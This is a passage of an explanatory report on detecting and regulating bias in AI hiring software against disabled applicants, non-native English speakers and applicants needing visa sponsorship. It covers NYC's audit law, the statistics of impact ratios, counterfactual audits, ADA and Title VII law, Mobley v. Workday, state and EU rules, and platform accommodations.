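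The system should score each résumé separately from 0 to 100, rather than pass or fail it or choose between two résumés. If the score differences within pairs have a standard deviation of about 10 points, 400 pairs would be enough to reliably detect a penalty of about 1.5 points, because the standard error would be 10/√400, or 0.5 points.

Testing recommendations would take longer because they depend on users' behaviour. A researcher could create pairs of job-seeker accounts that differ only in their answer to the sponsorship question, make the same searches and clicks on both for several weeks, and compare the pay and seniority of the jobs each account is shown. Some jobs at employers that do not sponsor visas should be missing from the account that needs sponsorship, so the comparison should focus on employers that do. Hiding those employers' jobs would keep candidates from the employers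 most likely to hire them.

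## Bias audits and human review, and what they miss

A paired test needs invented applicants, but an employer that already uses hiring software can also compare how often the software selected real applicants from different groups, as most bias audits do. The employer can also change one detail in an application and rescore it, or have people review the software's decisions. All of these checks can reveal bias, but most audits cover only race and sex, and the same methods work less well for disability, language and visa status.

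### What New York City requires

Most audits report an impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The 0.80 warning line in the earlier payroll example is known as the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination.

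Employers in New York City have had to publish these ratios for some hiring software since July 2023, under the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021). The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that software using AI or statistical modelling to substantially help assess applicants must have had an independent audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it, and explain how to request a reasonable accommodation.

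The audit has to cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but it can leave out disability, first language and immigration status. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found industry lobbying helped keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the law. The racial categories are a poor substitute for data on immigrants, because an "Asian" category combines people born in New York with people who arrived last year and need a visa.

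The law also leaves out some of the filters described in earlier sections. It protects only people who have applied for a specific job, so a platform doesn't need to audit how it chooses which vacancies to show job seekers. A knockout question about sponsorship or a six-month limit on employment gaps probably doesn't need an audit either, because the law's definition covers techniques that use software to determine which inputs matter, and in these cases the employer has chosen the criterion itself.

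Employers do not have to change anything if an audit shows a low ratio, though they must still obey discrimination law.

### Few audits, and gaps in their data

Gerchick and colleagues searched for published audits from July 2023 to November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. Sharma and Molamohammadi report that an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found that 5% of employers had posted the required reports. Employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered, and an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption, so neither figure measures how many employers broke the law.

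New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 has been weak. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency now has more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement. The prediction covers the agency's work in general, so it may not mean more action on hiring software.

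The published audits are also hard to interpret. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of them, always for race or for race and sex combined. But 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for most. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this missing data could change the results. If all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. If they instead resembled the applicants whose details were known, the share would be 28%.

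About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data instead of data from real applicants, and in one case the test data included scores from a random number generator. Such audits can't show how the software treats people. Employers may also rely on data pooled from several companies, so readers may learn little about an employer from the ratio it publishes.

Audits of software that produces scores can also miss bias because they count how many people in each group score above the median, even if the employer's cutoff is much higher. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the software takes 2 points off everyone in a small group. About 42% of that group would score above the median, compared with 50% of the others, so the impact ratio would be 0.84. If the employer interviews only the top 15%, about 10.8% of the group would get through, and the ratio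 would be 0.72. The audit would therefore report a ratio above the warning line, even though the shortlist's ratio is below it.

### Why disability is hard to audit

Adding disability to the law would not be enough to make these audits informative. In this invented case, 2,000 people apply for jobs at a large employer, and 100 of them disclose a disability:

| | Disclosed a disability | Everyone else |
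|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 1,900 |
| Selected | 20 | 475 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 25% |

The impact ratio is 20/25, or 0.8. If the software had selected one fewer disabled applicant, the ratio would have been 0.76, below the warning line.

To judge whether chance could explain the gap, an auditor can divide it by its standard error, which measures how much such gaps vary by luck. Overall, the employer selected 24.75% of applicants, so:

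z = (0.25 − 0.20) ÷ √[0.2475 × 0.7525 × (1/100 + 1/1,900)] = 0.05 ÷ 0.044 = 1.13

Researchers usually want a value of at least 1.96 before they rule out chance. Here, a gap this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the software treated both groups equally. The data are compatible with a true impact ratio from about 0.54, which would be a severe disadvantage for disabled applicants, to 1.19, which would favour them.

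The result is therefore not evidence that the software is fair. At the same selection rates, about 300 people would have to disclose a disability for the gap to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and about 600 for an audit to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At the same disclosure rate, that would require 6,000 or 12,000 applicants in total, and few employers have that many for similar jobs. Pooling data from several employers would give a larger sample but would mix different cutoffs and accommodations.

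A single selection rate for disabled applicants can also hide how people with a particular disability fare. Suppose that 10 of the 100 disabled applicants are blind, and the software rejects all of them because they cannot use its test but selects 20 of the other 90. The overall rate is still 20%. Even an auditor who looked at blind applicants separately could not be sure that the test was at fault, since ten people with a 25% chance each would all be rejected by chance about one time in 18. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) criticises a related rule in Local Law 144, which lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. If the same rule applied to types of disability, the auditor could omit the blind applicants. Watching one blind person attempt the test would reveal the problem much sooner.

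Applicants who do not disclose a disability also distort the figures. Suppose another 200 of the 1,900 are disabled but did not say so, and the software also selected 20% of them. The selection rate for people without a disability would then be 25.6%, and the true ratio 0.78. The published ratio is slightly higher because the comparison group includes disabled people who face the same disadvantage.

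The range is far wider if applicants leave the question blank. Gerchick and colleagues set limits on a group's selection rate with this formula, where x is the number of people whose group is unknown:

selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

If 300 people in the invented case had left the question blank, the selection rate for disabled applicants could be anywhere from 20/400 to 320/400, or 5% to 80%. These extremes assume that all 300 are disabled and that the software either rejected or selected all of them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate of people whose group is unknown. Employers already have this figure, and it would narrow the range. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) similarly proposes nine disclosures that require no extra demographic data.

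New York does not let auditors guess people's race or sex when that data is missing. Guessing who is disabled would be even less reliable and more intrusive.

### Changing a trait and rescoring

A counterfactual audit is a paired test on the employer's own system, using real or invented applications. It avoids the shortage of disclosed cases. Two studies from August 2026 show what such an audit can add and how its design can go wrong.

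*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) looked for individual decisions that protected traits had changed. Barach had no access to a commercial hiring system, so he trained a simple model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, and treated a positive prediction as advancing in a hiring process. He then rescored 14,653 people after changing their sex, race and age group to those of the favoured groups.

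This changed 8% of the decisions. In about 130 cases (0.9%), the model had rejected someone it would otherwise have advanced. Barach sorted all the decisions by how much the score had moved. The 5% with the largest changes contained 55% of these wrongly rejected people, while choosing 5% by group membership found only 6% of them. An employer with little time for review could use such a list to decide which files to reopen.

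The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because Barach used the same rescoring to define who had been wrongly rejected. An employer that had already rescored everyone could simply list all 130. Nor should an employer automatically reverse every flagged decision. The other 7.1% were people who had advanced but would have been rejected after the reset, so reversing every decision would reject about eight people for every one it advanced.

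Even then, the impact ratio for women would rise only from 0.08 to 0.45. Education and working hours differed between men and women in the census data, and Barach left both unchanged because he counted them as merit. A counterfactual audit can therefore find no direct use of a trait while proxies for it still produce a large gap.

The other study, the ManpowerGroup audit by Yashwant and colleagues described earlier, compared invented candidates with versions of the same candidates that added signals such as disability. Average scores rose by only 0.001 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. But candidates moved four or five places on average in a list of 100, and 8% to 16% of those in the original top ten fell out of the top ten.

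It is unclear whether the traits caused that movement. A language model wrote each version, so incidental changes in wording may have caused some of it. A version rewritten without any new trait would have shown how much movement to expect from rewording alone.

A more serious flaw in the rankings was that Yashwant and colleagues ranked candidates only against others with the same version, so those with a disability signal never competed with the originals. If the software had taken the same number of points off all of them, their order would not have changed, and no measure based on rank would have shown a difference in treatment. Only the score comparison could have revealed the penalty. An auditor can avoid this problem by changing one candidate at a time and leaving the competitors unchanged.

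These audits work best for a trait that an applicant states in one place. An auditor can change the answer to a disability or sponsorship question from "yes" to "no" and leave the rest of the application alone. For the bookkeeper, that would show whether the software penalises her for saying she needs a visa.

An auditor can't change a speaker's accent by editing a single field. The whole recording would have to be replaced with another speaker or a cloned voice, which could also change the pace, tone and sound quality. Written English is somewhat easier to test, because an editor can correct the grammar and keep the facts. The ManpowerGroup audit did not test the effect of grammar, because the system it examined converts every résumé into a structured English summary before ranking it.

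Real career histories are even harder to test. To remove the bookkeeper's eight-month gap, an auditor has to change something else on her résumé. Extending her previous job gives her more experience, while shifting her earlier jobs to close the gap makes her career start later. If illness also kept her from finishing a course or taking a promotion, nobody knows what her résumé would have looked like without it. The auditor can test how the software treats the gap, but not how it treats everything else her illness changed.

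Rescoring also misses applicants who have no score to change. A blind applicant, for example, may never get a score if a screen reader cannot interpret the test.

### When several vendors build one system

A system can discriminate even if every part passes an audit. Suppose an employer buys its résumé screening, online test and video interview from three vendors. At each stage, disabled applicants pass at 90% of the rate of other applicants. Each vendor can report an impact ratio of 0.9, but the ratio across all three stages is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

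An employer could find this by comparing the people who applied with those left at the end. Finding the cause is harder, as Sharma and Molamohammadi show with a fictional example. An employer licenses a screening platform that contains another company's matching model. Eighteen months later, the platform's owner buys that company, and the version of the model in use no longer matches the fairness documents the employer received. A recruiter then notices that the system is removing too many people from certain groups.

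The vendor blames the cutoffs the employer chose, while the employer blames the model, which it cannot inspect. Nobody can establish whether the problem began before the takeover, because no one has records of the whole system. Even if they found the cause, the vendor could not change the cutoffs and the employer could not retrain the model.

Sharma and Molamohammadi based this on a review of research and law, not on measurements, so it illustrates how responsibility can get lost but not how often that happens. The incentives it describes are real, though. Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for the audit and places no such duty on the vendor, which can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. (Whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination is a separate question, which the next section covers.)

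They recommend testing the complete system before use, after major updates and at least every quarter. They also suggest recording the software version, settings and cutoff used for each decision. If the bookkeeper complained six months after a rejection, the employer could rerun her application through the same configuration. None of these proposals has been tested in practice, but an employer needs such a record to investigate any complaint.

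### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Employers often present human review as the safeguard against all these problems. It works only if reviewers look at the applications the software rejected and are willing to overrule it. The UK regulator's evidence, described earlier, suggests that managers often don't look at those applications and aren't willing to overrule the software.

Reviewers may also adopt the software's bias. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 study by Wilson and colleagues, as evidence that biased recommendations from language models change people's hiring decisions and limit their autonomy. When this happens, a manager's approval is not an independent check on the software.

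People may also decide unfairly without such influence. *From bias to balance* (Recouvreur, 2026) describes research on disability and hiring at Australia's Macquarie University. In one experiment, 238 human resources professionals selected disabled candidates 34% of the time when the decision was complex, compared with a neutral benchmark of 50%. The gap was much smaller for simple decisions. The researchers attribute this to people relying more on stereotypes when a decision is mentally demanding.

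If each choice was between a disabled candidate and an equally qualified one without a disability, as the benchmark implies, the disabled candidate was chosen about half as often (34% versus 66%, a ratio of 0.52). In the largest résumé experiment with language models, the equivalent ratio was 0.94. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the results give no reason to assume that human review will remove a disability penalty.

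The Macquarie researchers also tested two kinds of AI assistance. Standard AI focused on efficiency or technical criteria. "Inclusion-focused" AI prompted participants to consider the skills the job required, pointed out fairness concerns and discouraged stereotypes. In complex decisions, participants using the inclusion-focused AI selected disabled candidates significantly more often than those using standard AI, in some cases nearly twice as often. The inclusion-focused AI also reduced bias in simpler decisions.

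This suggests that an employer can improve decisions by changing what the software shows reviewers. But in some scenarios, participants selected disabled candidates more often than the neutral benchmark. As with the GPT-4 instructions described earlier, this may reflect better judgement or a new preference. To find out which, researchers would need to use candidates with different qualifications and check whether participants chose the stronger one more often.

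The Macquarie result and the study by Wilson and colleagues are compatible, since both suggest that people respond to what the software recommends or emphasises. Human review will therefore tend to be only as fair as the advice reviewers receive. As a precaution, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the software's score.

Employers also have to choose which files people review. In the invented case of 2,000 applicants, equal selection rates would have given disabled applicants five more places. If bias caused that shortfall, five people who should have advanced are among the 1,505 rejections. A manager who reread a random 10% of the rejected files would find, on average, 0.5 of those five people. Rereading the files of all 80 rejected applicants who disclosed a disability would cover all five and take about half as long. Barach found that reviewing by group was inefficient,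 but the groups in his data were large; women alone made up a third of the records. Someone outside the hiring team could do the rereading so that the hiring manager does not learn who disclosed a disability.

To test whether its reviewers catch the software's mistakes, an employer could take 50 applications that experts have judged strong, give them low scores and mix them into the normal queue. If reviewers still advance 45, human review is catching errors of that kind. If they advance only five, the software is in effect making the decision.

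## Disability and language discrimination law, and the cases testing it

Whether a rejected applicant has a legal claim depends on which trait the software penalised and where she applied. In the United States, disabled applicants have the clearest rights, because the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) directly covers tests and selection criteria. Non-native speakers must usually argue that a language requirement discriminates by national origin, often through a legal theory that federal agencies no longer enforce. People who need visa sponsorship rely mostly on the immigration-related hiring law described earlier.

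### Three ADA duties, applied to one test

Suppose an employer covered by the ADA gives payroll applicants an online test in two parts. In the first, they click on incorrect figures in a payslip as it scrolls up the screen. In the second, they rate statements such as "I often feel low for no reason". The software combines the results and rejects the bottom half of applicants.

First, the ADA forbids selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out an individual with a disability", unless the employer shows them to be job-related and consistent with business necessity. The bookkeeper can see which figures are wrong, but her hands are too slow to click on them in time. The employer could probably justify asking applicants to check a payslip, but it would struggle to justify making the payslip scroll, since real ones don't move. Another provision requires employers to give tests in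 a way that measures the intended skill, rather than an applicant's impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills.

Because the law refers to "an individual", a disabled applicant can challenge the way a test treated her, even if the employer has too few disabled applicants for an audit to find a pattern.

The second duty is to provide a reasonable accommodation for a limitation the employer knows about, unless this would cause undue hardship. The bookkeeper will normally have to ask for this, perhaps requesting a page without moving content and keyboard controls. If the test starts as soon as she opens the link, she may not learn what to ask for until the test is already under way. The employer can breach this duty even if the test measures payroll skill fairly for most people.

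The third duty is to make no medical inquiry before a job offer. An employer may ask whether an applicant can do the job's tasks, but not whether she has a disability. After a conditional offer, it may require a medical examination if everyone entering that kind of job must take one. The statements about mood are the problem under this rule. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a personality test capable of revealing mental illness was a medical examination, even though the employer used it to decide promotions. Questions about punctuality or teamwork would be much safer. In its complaint against Criteria, the ACLU makes a similar argument about an emotion test.

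If the mood questions amount to a medical inquiry, the employer would have to remove them or wait to ask them until it had made a job offer. Giving the bookkeeper extra time would not make the questions lawful, and neither would evidence that cheerful people do better payroll work.

### When an accent or language requirement is national-origin discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on national origin but doesn't mention language. Courts treat accent as closely tied to national origin, so an employer can reject someone for an accent only if it materially interferes with the job.

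Manuel Fragante, an immigrant from the Philippines, had the top score on a written exam for a clerk's job at Honolulu's motor vehicle office, but his interviewers found him hard to understand. In 1989 a federal appeals court upheld his rejection because the clerk had to answer questions from the public. Another appeals court had ruled for Donaciano Carino in 1984, after the University of Oklahoma demoted him from supervising a dental laboratory. His accent did not stop him from doing that job.

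The same reasoning applies to English requirements, which can be only as strict as the work needs.

Automated interviews make it harder to judge whether an accent would interfere with the job. Fragante's interviewers were people, so their difficulty understanding him was at least some evidence of how well customers would. If software mistranscribes many of an applicant's words, that mainly shows how well the software works, and her future colleagues might understand every word. An employer that rejected her because of that transcript would still need evidence that her accent would interfere with the job.

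She would also have to choose a legal theory. To prove intentional discrimination, she would have to show that the employer meant to exclude people of her origin, which employers usually don't. A disparate impact claim does not depend on the employer's intentions.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Supreme Court established disparate-impact liability in the 1971 case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, so a president cannot repeal it, though federal agencies can stop enforcing it.

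In January 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) took down its guidance on AI in hiring, including documents on disability and on Title VII. In April, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's rules on disparate impact under Title VII are unconstitutional.

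The passage of this opinion quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) accepts disparate impact theory as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination", with liability only when unequal results strongly suggest intent. Some reports overstated the opinion, including Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), which described it as declaring disparate impact liability under Title VII unconstitutional.

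The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* lists three limits that the opinion would place on these claims:

- Employers would face only a low bar for showing business necessity.
- Applicants would need strong proof that the practice caused the disparity.
- Applicants would have to identify an alternative that works equally well.

If courts adopted these limits, a non-native speaker would find it much harder to challenge an automated interview. The employer could say it needs a fast way to handle thousands of recordings. She would have to prove that transcription errors lowered her group's scores, an effect the best available study did not find, and then propose an equally effective alternative. Having people correct the transcripts might not qualify if it cost far more.

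The DOJ opinion is not a court ruling, and it leaves private plaintiffs' claims and state-law claims intact, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). It focuses on race under Title VII. The ADA separately bans criteria that screen out disabled people, so the opinion threatens language claims more directly than disability claims.

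On June 30, the EEOC rescinded two more documents, both nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). In the autumn, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices. These are presumably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Withdrawing them would remove the official federal source for the 0.80 warning line, but employers in New York City would still have to publish impact ratios.

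Applicants can still sue under Title VII or the ADA, but they must first file a charge with the EEOC, generally within 180 days, or 300 days where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. Even if the EEOC does not pursue the case, it can issue a notice that gives the applicant 90 days to sue. A successful disparate impact claim can lead to back pay or a court order to change the practice, but not to compensation for distress. Applicants can seek that compensation for intentional discrimination and, in many cases, for a refusal to accommodate.

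Applicants who sue on their own lose the EEOC's help with evidence. The agency can demand an employer's records during an investigation, but a private applicant usually has to persuade a judge that her claim is plausible before she can see any.

### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's applicant tracking system. All of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers.

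US discrimination law regulates employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. The court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

That July, Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Her reasoning had three steps:

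1. The federal laws define "employer" to include an employer's agent.
2. A company can become an agent if an employer hands it a traditional function, such as hiring.
3. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers let its software reject some applicants and advance others.

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers use it without knowing this. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know before it could be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, no one would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

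But she said a spreadsheet company is not an agent when an employer uses its product to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. By that reasoning, a vendor probably isn't an agent if its software only applies an employer's knockout question about visa sponsorship, but it might be one if its model determines how much an employment gap should count.

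Lin rejected the claim that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley had found the vacancies himself and had not shown that Workday finds candidates for employers. That defence might be harder to make for a job-matching platform that recommends people to recruiters. Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Her order did not decide whether Mobley's factual allegations were true, because she had to assume that they were.

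### The age collective

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. According to the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), evidence common to all of them could show whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants. The only effect of preliminary certification is that the court approves a notice telling people they can join. More than 15,000 have since joined.

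The collective covers only age claims. Disabled applicants who want to sue together depend on a separate request for a class action, which Lin has not ruled on.

Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, although appeals courts for two other regions, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have accepted it. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately because an appeal would not end the case sooner, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

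### What the ruling of June 22, 2026 decided

The part of the case most closely related to employment gaps concerns another plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma. In March 2026 Lin dismissed her disability claim but allowed her to amend it. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the complaint did not allege that the screening tools could detect her conditions.

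The new complaint gave a possible explanation, alleging that hiring algorithms can pick up proxies for poor health, such as medical leave or "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery", and screen out applicants because of them. Workday replied that Lin had not permitted a new theory about proxies.

On June 22 Lin allowed the allegations to proceed because they fell within the amendments she had permitted. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain this reasoning, citing the order, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Lin did not find that Workday's tools look for medical leave or discriminate against anyone. The bookkeeper's eight-month gap resembles the patterns in the complaint, but the ruling is not evidence that Workday's software would penalise it.

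A Workday spokesperson told HR Dive that "the claims in the suit are false," adding that customers control their own hiring and that the tools consider only job qualifications, not traits such as disability. If that is accurate, the tools do not directly use a recorded disability. That would not fully answer the claim about proxies, because software can treat continuous employment as a qualification.

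The plaintiffs still have to show how a proxy for health would enter the score. Three features are in dispute. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the application and labels the match from "strong" to "low". This description does not include employment dates. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters.

### The case since September 2026

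On September 14 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the collective. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data did not include it. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not.

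That last comparison is a fair challenge to the claim that the software caused the rejections, but a weak test of it, because rejection is the normal result everywhere. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, that the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who said people submitted more than 356 million applications through the system in 2024 and received more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications, so a modest penalty could easily go unnoticed in a few people's application histories.

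For the same reason, 100 rejections prove little on their own. Someone with a 1 in 13 chance of success each time would almost never be rejected 100 times in a row. With a 1 in 50 chance, about 13% of people would be (0.98 to the power of 100). People who get an offer also tend to stop applying, so those with the longest runs of rejections are not typical.

Better evidence would compare how often disabled and other applicants advanced with a feature on and with it off. Workday has bias-testing data, but on June 1 Lin ruled that attorney-client privilege protects it, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A vendor can therefore publicly claim to test its products rigorously while withholding at least some of the results from the people suing it.

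### State and EU rules on AI hiring

States have added their own rules as federal enforcement has declined. The EU also regulates recruitment software, but its timetable has been in doubt. Coverage of the three groups varies:

| Rule | Start date | Disability | Language | Need for sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California civil rights regulations | October 1, 2025 | Yes | Yes, including accent and English requirements | Partly, through immigration status |
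| Illinois HB 3773 | January 1, 2026 | Yes | Through national origin and ancestry | Partly, for people already authorized to work |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Replaced by SB 26-189 in May 2026 | Yes | Yes, including limited English | Not named |
| EU AI Act, recruitment rules | Originally August 2, 2026; delay proposed | Yes, with other EU law | Through ethnic origin | Mostly not |

California has the most detailed rules, which apply the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act to software that filters résumés, runs games or analyses voices and faces. An employer may have to accommodate a disabled applicant whose reaction time or facial expression affects the score, and a game that reveals a disability may count as a medical inquiry. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

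California employers cannot reject people for an accent unless it materially interferes with the job, and they cannot demand better English than the job needs. State rules also ban discrimination by immigration status except where federal immigration law requires it. It is less clear whether an employer that declines to sponsor anyone for a visa breaks that rule.

In the June ruling, Lin let plaintiffs who live outside California sue under the state's law because they alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also held that a vendor acting as an agent can be directly liable for its own conduct, even if its customer is not.

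Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if they didn't intend it. Employers must tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, and they may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected trait. The state's civil rights law also protects "work authorization status". This should help the bookkeeper while her permit is valid, but it doesn't clearly entitle her to sponsorship when the permit expires.

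Colorado's 2024 act was unusual in naming limited English proficiency as a protected trait. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on May 14. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes Colorado as requiring reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but that was the central duty of the 2024 act. Employers should check SB 26-189 itself for their duties and the start date.

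Connecticut has gone further by ruling out one defense. Since October 1, 2026, employers there cannot defend against a discrimination claim by arguing that an automated tool made the decision, Mills reports. The state's civil rights agency may consider bias testing, but testing does not guarantee protection. Duties to notify applicants begin in October 2027.

The EU AI Act classifies software for targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. Vendors will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, make the software accessible to disabled people and allow human oversight. Employers will have to tell candidates that they use it. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2, 2027 at the latest. Guidance written before any change will still give the original date, so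 the current text of the act is a safer source.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited most uses of AI to infer emotions in the workplace, and the European Commission interprets "workplace" to include recruitment. An employer in the EU therefore generally cannot use software that labels a candidate "angry" from her face or voice.

The act works alongside older EU laws against discrimination based on disability and ethnic origin. A language requirement can breach the law on ethnic origin if it excludes one ethnic group more often without good reason. But these laws do not cover different treatment based on nationality, so they offer little help to someone from outside the EU whom an employer rejects for needing a visa.

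## What recruitment platforms have tried and could change

Platforms offer more support to disabled applicants than to non-native speakers or people who need visas. Most of this support is help with taking tests, and today it includes extra time, captions and human scoring. For language and visa needs, there are more proposals than documented features.

Few of these responses have been independently tested. One exception is LinkedIn's re-ranking of candidates, which the company designed to correct for gender. Employers can also delete identity details, let applicants use AI writing help, or instruct a language model to avoid disability bias. These measures have had mixed results, as described earlier.

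### Notice, and somewhere to ask

Applicants need to know what a test involves before they can ask for changes to it. According to HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), applicants learn this in advance and can click a button to request accommodations. But the ACLU alleges that when D.K., the deaf tax adviser, applied for promotion at Intuit, her invitation mentioned timed video, essay and multiple-choice questions but not accommodations, and that its only contact address was for technical support. She knew how to request accommodations because she already worked at Intuit.

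Illinois law requires employers filling jobs in the state to tell applicants before a video interview that AI will analyse it, explain how the AI works and get their consent, according to the ACLU's *Know Your Digital Rights*. The ACLU also warns that recruitment chatbots often fail to understand requests for accommodations, so notices should include contact details for a person.

Most vendors send accommodation requests to the employer. According to HireVue's *ADA Compliance Steps*, applicants can click for additional time on the first page of the interview but have to contact the hiring company about anything else. The testing company Criteria gives similar advice in its *Disability Accommodations*. Sending requests to the employer makes legal sense because the employer owes the accommodation, but the requests may then reach the people who decide whom to hire. The College Board, which runs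 US school exams, tells its own job applicants to contact their recruiter if they need an alternative to a recorded interview (*What if I need an accommodation related to interview recording?*).

In US federal hiring, a separate team handles requests for accommodations on online tests. The application form asks whether a disability will interfere with the tests, and a Reasonable Accommodations Help Desk then emails the applicant, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *How do I request a reasonable accommodation for the assessment process?* An employer copying this arrangement should also hide the answer from the hiring manager. Applicants must ask before they start the test, which is a weakness because someone who discovers a barrier partway through is too late.

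A separate mailbox and a person to answer it cost little, but it is less clear whether they lead to more disabled people being hired. The Institute for Employment Studies' evidence review, *Recruiting disabled people and people with health conditions* (2026), gives one star to the advice that adverts should mention accommodations and three stars to training managers on disability. In a 2026 trial, people who took interactive video training on blindness and low vision were more likely than those who took standard training to hire qualified candidates with vision loss.

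### Extra time, captions and other formats

Applicants do not have to disclose a disability to use a feature that is open to everyone. According to OPM's *How to request a reasonable accommodation*, the US government allows screen readers on its unsupervised tests and lets any applicant turn on captions or have a person read the screen aloud.

Commercial platforms leave more decisions about accommodations to the employer. interviewstream lists captions, keyboard navigation and extra time, but applicants get them only if the employer's settings allow it. HiPeople says applicants may be able to pause between tests or take a different version. HireVue supports extra time on most interview types, but employers can switch it off. The vendors' descriptions don't include figures on how many applicants get these accommodations or how they score afterwards.

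Human scoring is the main alternative to AI scoring. On HireVue, applicants who refuse AI scoring record the same interview, and recruiters rate it on the scale that the software's trainers used. If a recruiter needs ten minutes per applicant, rating 50 of them would take a little over eight hours.

HireVue also sends an answer to a person if the software detects too little content in it, for example because the applicant was hard to understand or the microphone failed. This check might miss a long transcript with half the words wrong, because it could still contain enough text to pass.

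Some HireVue customers ask questions in sign language and accept signed answers. HireVue does not score these interviews, so a person has to judge them.

### How opting out can mark an applicant

HireVue tells applicants that refusing AI scoring will not exclude them. But an applicant without a score stands out if nearly everyone else has one.

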